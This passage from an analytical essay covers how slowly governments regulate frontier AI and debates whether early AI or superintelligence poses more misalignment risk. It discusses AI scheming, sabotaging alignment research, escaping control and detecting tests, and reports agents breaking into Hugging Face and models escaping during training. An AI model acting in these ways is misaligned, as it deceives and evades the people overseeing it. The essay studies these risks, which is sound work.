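These are single cases and not strictly comparable. The UK institute only had to repair an existing testing program, and a government starting from nothing would need much longer. But the difference is large. Officials can learn of a danger and begin testing for it before the next model is released, while several models come out in the time it takes to pass a law.

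A lack of warning doesn't explain most of the delay. In June, intelligence agencies said the timeline for AI-powered attacks on advanced systems "is not years, it is months", as NTD reported in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Officials do depend on companies to notice problems first, though, and Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own break-ins.

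The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argued that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged policymakers' first steps to be at least a year behind the technology.

### What European law requires

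The EU has the most comprehensive AI law, but legislators designed much of it for other problems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

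| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates nonconsensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

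The postponements matter less for misalignment than they appear to, because "high-risk" in the act mostly describes uses like scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The chapter on general-purpose models is more relevant, and it kept its original date. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

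Companies also lack technical standards that define compliance. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them for high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

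### American law, old and new

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members were far from agreement and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a September White House accord left companies to police themselves.

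Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. The Illinois legislature passed its law in May, and the governor signed it on July 6. It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Illinois modeled its law on the other two as part of a push for a national framework built by states, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

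States can therefore copy each other quickly, but their penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter. Congress could also suspend state laws before replacing them with anything as strict. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, or about seven of Anthropic's five-month intervals (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

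Regulators can skip the slowest step, waiting for new laws, by using existing ones. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

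These cases could make companies more honest about safety, and the commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. But consumer law protects customers, so it may not cover a dangerous model that no customer uses. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a permanent loss of control.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was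 a priority for the next Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Stanton (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

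### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party would test each model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training.
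3. Every frontier company would have to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, who would work much as bank supervisors do.
4. A "speed limit" would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Companies whose models reached set capability thresholds could not train or deploy them further without matching gains in safety and security.

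Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the legal wait would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Ninety days is over half the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. If AI research cut that interval to two months, a 90-day wait would exceed it and start to determine the pace of releases.

Amodei wants binding rules because a single company that defects could endanger everyone, even if the others are careful. His own proposals show how quickly a bill can become outdated. In June he wanted government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration. By November he also wanted government to control training and internal use. Even if Congress had passed the June proposal in five months, which would have been record speed, he would already have considered it too weak.

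### What governments can test

A government may be able to judge a model but lack the legal power to stop it, or the reverse. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test the strongest public models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

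The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. But it can no longer use the test to measure whether the next model is better, because models now always pass it. Models went from first beating the institute's small, weakly defended network in April to always passing its hardest test about eight months later.

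VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) is the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime".

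If that is accurate, the American government is not as far behind as its statutes suggest. But outsiders can't tell what standard officials applied or whether they treated competitors equally, and the next administration could end the practice without a vote. In his second principle, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, partly to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

### The cryptography disclosures

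On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

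Private talks about more serious findings had begun by then or soon afterwards. VandeHei reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government first. They named no algorithms and said the newer US standards were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

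Reports that the NSA asked the companies to stop this research are credible but unconfirmed. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of it, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei separately attributes a request to the administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied.

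One encouraging part of the episode is that officials heard of the danger before the public and could prepare a warning, but they heard because the companies chose to tell them. A private request to pause works best when a company has little to gain from refusing, and these companies had no obvious commercial reason to break internet encryption. They would give up far more if they agreed to pause automated AI research.

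### The danger of legislating too early

Faster legislation can also do harm, which Amodei says is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

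The EU's experience partly supports this. The AI Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models if legislators had passed the 2021 proposal unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act still overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments delayed the rules without fixing them (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

Rules can also entrench the leading companies. Suppose an audit costs $20 million. That is about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, but 4 percent of a smaller developer's $500 million budget. Amodei proposes limiting the rules to the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not a challenger about to catch up.

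Leading companies also write many of the proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework explained how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than it explained the measurements, thresholds and assessors that federal oversight needs to work. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a narrower override, limited to the safety functions a federal law would cover. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

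These objections apply much less to hiring testers and securing access to models. Officials can redirect a skilled team when the danger changes, and the team's work gives them better information for writing rules. *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments need a long time to build this capacity, so waiting for certainty may leave them too little time to prepare.

### Whether the lag shrinks or grows

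One view is that governments will be furthest behind when transformative AI first arrives, because their institutions will be new, they will have no precedents, and they will face little public pressure to act. All three problems should ease with experience. In 2026, alarm did seem to speed up the response. The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation within months, the UK institute repaired its testing in about nine weeks, and American voters made AI a concern for the incoming Congress. This would support the claim that misalignment risk peaks early.

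The other view is that AI research will speed up faster than governments can. In the formula above, suppose *L* starts at 30 months and *G* at 5, so rules arrive six models late. If alarm cuts *L* to 12 months, they arrive only 2.4 models late. But if automated research also cuts *G* to one month, they arrive 12 models late, even though the government has become two and a half times as fast.

How much *G* will fall is uncertain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but are less sure how much it will accelerate AI overall. Some parts of *L* are hard to shorten at all, because courts have to hear both sides and legislators have to negotiate a majority for a bill even if AI drafts it in an afternoon.

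The first view looks more plausible for testing and emergency requests, because officials have managed both within the life of a single model, while the second looks more plausible for legislation. A legislature could combine the two by giving an agency the power to update tests and thresholds without a new vote. The agency's response time would then matter more than the legislature's, and a compulsory wait between models would stop *G* from collapsing. But Congress would have to pass that law first, and if the Congress that meets in January took 18 months, it would finish in mid-2028. Anthropic would have released three or four more models by then at its recent pace, and perhaps many more if AI is doing the research by that point.

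## The reply that superintelligence will be built under worse conditions

A law that comes several models late could still be in time if those models were fairly harmless. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the first transformative systems will mostly be harmless, at least directly. In *The case against AI control research*, published in January 2025, he argues that most of the danger comes from superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless researchers first solve technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

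Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes against its developers and succeeds. But he expects far more of the total risk to come from early AI failing to work out how to align its successors, which is the job people will most need it for.

### Research that looks right

In Wentworth's median scenario, a company builds AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and has experience only with weaker systems. The team accepts the answer, and the company lets the AI start improving itself. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late. Wentworth calls this kind of output "slop", and the AI needs no hidden plan to produce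 it.

In one of many variants, the AI might have learned to flatter people and argue cleverly for the team's favorite ideas. Someone might ask it to attack its own proposal or prove that the proposal will work, but Wentworth thinks finding an argument that convinces these particular researchers is much easier than solving the problem. A researcher might correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming and still get a wrong answer from it. Or the AI might find a real solution, which a large organization then simplifies until it no longer works.

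One commenter objected that several of these are failures of leadership, which would ruin any safety plan. Wentworth replied that better technical understanding makes such failures less likely. In a well-understood field like electrical engineering, managers can apply correct methods without inventing them, regulators can base rules on accepted models, and mediocre researchers find it harder to fool themselves.

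Another commenter asked whether people could judge the AI by its work on problems that are easy to check, since an AI that was solving old puzzles in physics could clearly produce more than slop. Wentworth expects the same AI to make breakthroughs in physics and produce slop in alignment, because of how developers train it. When the people or programs grading its work can recognize a correct answer, it has to be correct to score well. Otherwise, an answer that appeals to the graders' predictable biases can beat a better one.

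The part of this prediction about checkable fields has come true, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates. The part about alignment is harder to assess. Claude agents beat experienced researchers on alignment work that was scored by benchmarks, so it was closer to the problems that Wentworth expects AI to do well on.

A third commenter thought that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would know when it was writing slop. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model that can imitate an excellent researcher can also imitate a mediocre one, and that while it does so, it has no particular reason to consider what the excellent one would have written. He thought it would try to avoid slop only if its training rewarded that.

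He thinks adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help much. Each generation has to help align the next one and also get it to do the same for its own successor, so there are more places for the work to go wrong.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Engineers usually find a new machine's weaknesses by running it. In 1769, about 70 years after the first commercial steam pump, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. Pumps don't move, so they had never needed brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle reportedly ran into a wall. An alignment method could fail for a similar reason. It might work well on one model and fail on the next because of a flaw that developers could fix in a week, but they might not have that long if the next model is a superintelligence.

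In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two situations, which they call Before and After. In Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. People can learn from failures only in the first situation, and those lessons have to still work in the second.

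A supplement to the book, quoted in the discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, compares this to testing whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob has good reason to behave while the townspeople can still throw him out, so his conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the first point at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He adds "if there is one", because it isn't obvious that there has to be one.

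Yudkowsky takes several examples from history in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. This example fits AI best because developers expect to correct a misaligned system by retraining it or shutting it down, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent both.

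NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve, built up in the fuel lines during 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could have tested the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not have reproduced those 11 months exactly. Experience with earlier probes helped Mars Observer get most of the way to Mars, but it wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

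The main objection is that AI developers will get many attempts. In the same discussion of Bob, an alignment researcher describes a long series of Bobs, who start as interns and work their way up to managing teams, then towns, then provinces. If AIs tend to pursue their own ends, some should act on them too soon and get caught. To avoid this, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher therefore expects visible failures of growing size long before one could cause extinction. People might explain these failures away and miss every chance to fix the problem, but they would have had many chances.

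Yudkowsky thinks this confuses a large problem with its parts. In 1940 France could lose many skirmishes and keep fighting, but it could lose the war only once. Its Maginot Line fortifications did not cover the Ardennes forest, because planners thought an invading army would need at least three days to get through and French troops could move up in that time. The French learned that the plan was wrong when the Germans came through the forest, too late to build a different line.

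He is right that many survivable attempts can add up to one attempt at the whole problem. But we can't infer from this how likely that attempt is to fail. As one commenter put it, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new setting is dangerous only if it differs in a way that matters to the design.

Whether an AI can win clearly does matter, since one that behaves well only because it can't win will stop behaving well once it can. The argument about first attempts is therefore strongest if people can't tell such an AI from one that really has the intended aims and would keep behaving well. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without waiting for a better opportunity, as someone who expects early warnings would predict. But the newer Claude models that behaved better in the UK institute's tests also suspected more often that they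 were being tested.

An AI willing to wait would be harder to detect. One reader asked what would happen if every scheming AI were as willing to let a later model take over as to do it itself. Each could then wait for a stronger successor to act. The alignment researcher thought it unlikely that a model would both care only about taking over and identify with future models. AIs with a wider range of aims, or less loyalty to one another, would have more reason to act early.

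Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who expect trustworthy early AI to do much of the safety work are relying mainly on that earlier period going well.

### Less time and a larger prize

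The prize for building superintelligence will probably be larger than the prize for building the first transformative systems, and in the 2013 race model a larger prize makes developers less careful. Developers may also have less time, because AI that can do alignment research can also do capability research. Several commenters on Wentworth's essay doubted that safety would benefit from such AI.

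Suppose that at the current pace alignment needs ten more years of work and superintelligence needs five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment needs one year and superintelligence six months. Superintelligence still comes first, but by six months instead of five years, so a six-month pause in capability research would be enough for alignment to catch up. Early AI could make a pause much more useful, but developers would have to agree on one within a few months.

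The delays that companies have proposed or accepted so far would set AI back by much less than that. The table shows Lifland's estimates, from the AI Futures Project's model, of the median delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He considers these estimates highly uncertain.

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
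|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if one company keeps to it throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. He also doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

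Amodei is more optimistic about the technical problem, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he too wants AI companies to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He considers it dangerous for any company to let AI systems repeatedly build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Development of this kind would be the worst setting for the chain of research that Wentworth describes, because nobody would be checking any of the steps.

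Cotton-Barratt would place these conditions at the stage of mild superintelligence and expects them to improve once the theory has matured. But the theory can mature only if people keep control long enough to finish it.

### When alignment is not enough

Altman and Brockman gave a different reason to worry about later systems in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026). They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and wrote that even if developers align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

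This isn't strictly misalignment, because a perfectly aligned AI pursues the aims its developers intended. But developers can intend the wrong thing, or change their minds. If people can't follow what an AI is doing, they may not notice that it is competently carrying out a mistaken instruction. They also couldn't tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one that was pretending to be aligned.

This danger hardly exists with systems at about human level, and it grows as AI pulls further ahead of people. It would remain even if alignment tools kept up perfectly. Altman and Brockman would therefore loosen the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

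They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be or what should happen to a company that ignores it.

### How an early system could ruin what follows

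Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied to Wentworth that misaligned early systems could do lasting damage without killing anyone themselves. They could sabotage the research that people were relying on to align superintelligence. They could also escape, and developers might then feel forced to build a superintelligence they couldn't control. Shlegeris didn't estimate how likely this is, partly because an estimate would depend on detailed predictions about how powerful AI will develop.

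Safety research may be especially easy for a misaligned AI to sabotage because the results are harder to score. But the AI might not want to sabotage it. As one commenter pointed out, a superintelligence with different aims might destroy earlier AIs as readily as it would destroy people, so an early AI could have its own reasons to want alignment solved, or to slow capability research instead.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but had not yet debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

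Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth gave some reasons for his view. The critical systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as able as the greatest human scientists. AIs might not scheme by default, or they might fail to cooperate with each other. Reading a model's written reasoning might also still work well enough to catch scheming. This last reason looks weaker than it did in January 2025, since OpenAI's tests now indicate that the company can rely on that method less and less.

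Scheming would also make slop worse. Reviewers will find some of the mistakes that training leaves in an honest AI's work, but a deceptive AI can choose the mistakes they are least likely to find.

### Handing the work to trustworthy AI

Some of Wentworth's critics think he sets early AI too hard a task, because it doesn't have to solve the alignment of superintelligence straight away. One commenter's "exit plan" is the familiar proposal to build trustworthy AIs of roughly human level first and then hand them the problem.

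The plan would relieve the shortage of human reviewers, because people would only have to decide whether to trust the AI that wrote the research papers, instead of checking thousands of them. A trustworthy AI would also help if it couldn't find a solution, because it would tell people so and they could decide to wait. In Wentworth's scenario, by contrast, the company goes ahead because it believes it has an answer.

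But people would still have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy, mainly by testing it. In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher with more than 15 years' experience in AI wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that developers are losing the ability to test models without the models detecting that they are being watched. The researcher expects models to seem increasingly aligned even when they aren't, and thinks slowing down alone will not limit the long-term risk.

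If that is right, people could hand safety research to a misaligned AI because it had passed every test. That mistake would be worse than an ordinary research mistake, because people would have stopped checking. But the claim that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" may be too strong, since the study of o3 did reveal something about its motives.

### Evidence that persuades people to wait

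Early AI could also reduce later risk by frightening people. A year after Wentworth's essay appeared, one commenter wrote that it gave too little weight to this possibility. Systems between early transformative AI and superintelligence might produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous. People would then act more cautiously, except for developers who thought they could build superintelligence more safely than their rivals.

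Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI stopped training twice after models escaped. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until there are shared safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. But another commenter expected arms race pressure to outweigh people's fear, and the pauses so far have been short.

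The evidence might also become scarcer as models get better at recognizing tests. Good safeguards could reduce it too, by preventing the small disasters that would have alarmed people. The first serious failure could then involve a system too capable for the safeguards to stop. The same worry applies to most work on alignment. But Shlegeris's side can reasonably answer that catching an AI misbehaving also provides evidence, without the disaster.

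### The arithmetic of two stages

With two stages whose risks are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the total risk is

*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂.

The first row of the table uses the figures that a commenter made up for Wentworth's model.

| Early risk, *p*₁ | Later risk, *p*₂ | Points from early stage | Points from later stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10 | 89 | 99% |
| 20% | 25% | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 30 | 7 | 37% |

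The later stage contributes more risk than the early one whenever *p*₂ is greater than *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁). This cutoff is about 2 percent for an early risk of 2 percent, and 25 percent for an early risk of 20 percent. So if Wentworth's range for successful scheming covers most of the early danger, anyone who puts the risk from superintelligence above 25 percent should agree with him that most of the total risk comes later.

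Work on the early stage may still be worthwhile. The same commenter assumed that a billion dollars could either halve the early risk or cut the later risk from 99 to 98 percent. Cutting the later risk would double the world's small chance of surviving both stages, while halving the early risk would barely change it, but the commenter concluded that both were worth billions, given what is at stake.

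All these figures are based on a fixed *p*₂, but it probably depends a great deal on what happens in the early stage, including how long that stage lasts. In the discussion of *The problem*, a commenter estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AI of roughly human level before superintelligence arrived.

Suppose an early stage lasting one year carries a 10 percent risk and the later stage 60 percent, for a total of 64 percent. If the early stage instead lasts three years at the same yearly risk, and the threefold reduction applies to the later stage, the early risk rises to 27 percent and the later risk falls to 20 percent. The later stage then adds about 15 points, for a total of 42 percent, most of it from the early stage. In this example, slowing down lowers the total risk but also brings the early-peak claim closer to being true.

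Warnings can work in the other direction. Suppose the early risk is 10 percent, and if the world survives it, there is a 50 percent chance that a visible failure has alarmed people. The later risk is 20 percent if they are alarmed and 60 percent if they aren't, so the total risk is 46 percent. If better safeguards halve the early risk but also reduce the chance of a warning to 20 percent, the total rises to 54 percent. If developers publicize the attempts their safeguards catch, and this keeps the chance of a warning at 50 percent, the total falls to 43 percent.

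Undetected mistakes may matter most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the early stage carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If the world survives it, there is a 40 percent chance that the resulting alignment research contains a serious error, whether through sabotage or slop. Superintelligence carries a 90 percent risk if it is built on faulty research and a 10 percent risk if the research is sound. The risk at the later stage is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 42 percent, and the total risk across both stages is about 45 percent.

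Nearly all of this total comes from deaths in the later stage. But the early error causes about 30 points of it (0.95 × 0.4 × 80), because it raises the later risk by 80 points.

| Stage | Points, by when the harm happens | Points, by when the cause arises |
|---|---|---|
| Early transformative AI | 5 | 35 |
| Superintelligence | 40 | 10 |

People who consider the early period the most dangerous and people who consider superintelligence the most dangerous could be counting the same deaths at different points. Wentworth's own scenario begins with a mistake by early AI and the people checking its work. In this example, halving the chance of such a mistake would lower the total risk from 45 to 30 percent, while halving the chance of an early catastrophe would lower it only to about 43 percent. His dispute with Shlegeris is then partly about whether early mistakes are more likely to be honest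 or deliberate.

They could still disagree about how much danger would remain if the early work went well. If sound research left a 70 percent risk from superintelligence instead of 10 percent, the total risk would be 79 percent, of which only about 13 points would have an early cause. A risk that high could come from a problem too hard to solve in the time available, from a developer that ignored the solution in order to win, or from the loss of control that Altman and Brockman fear even with aligned AI.
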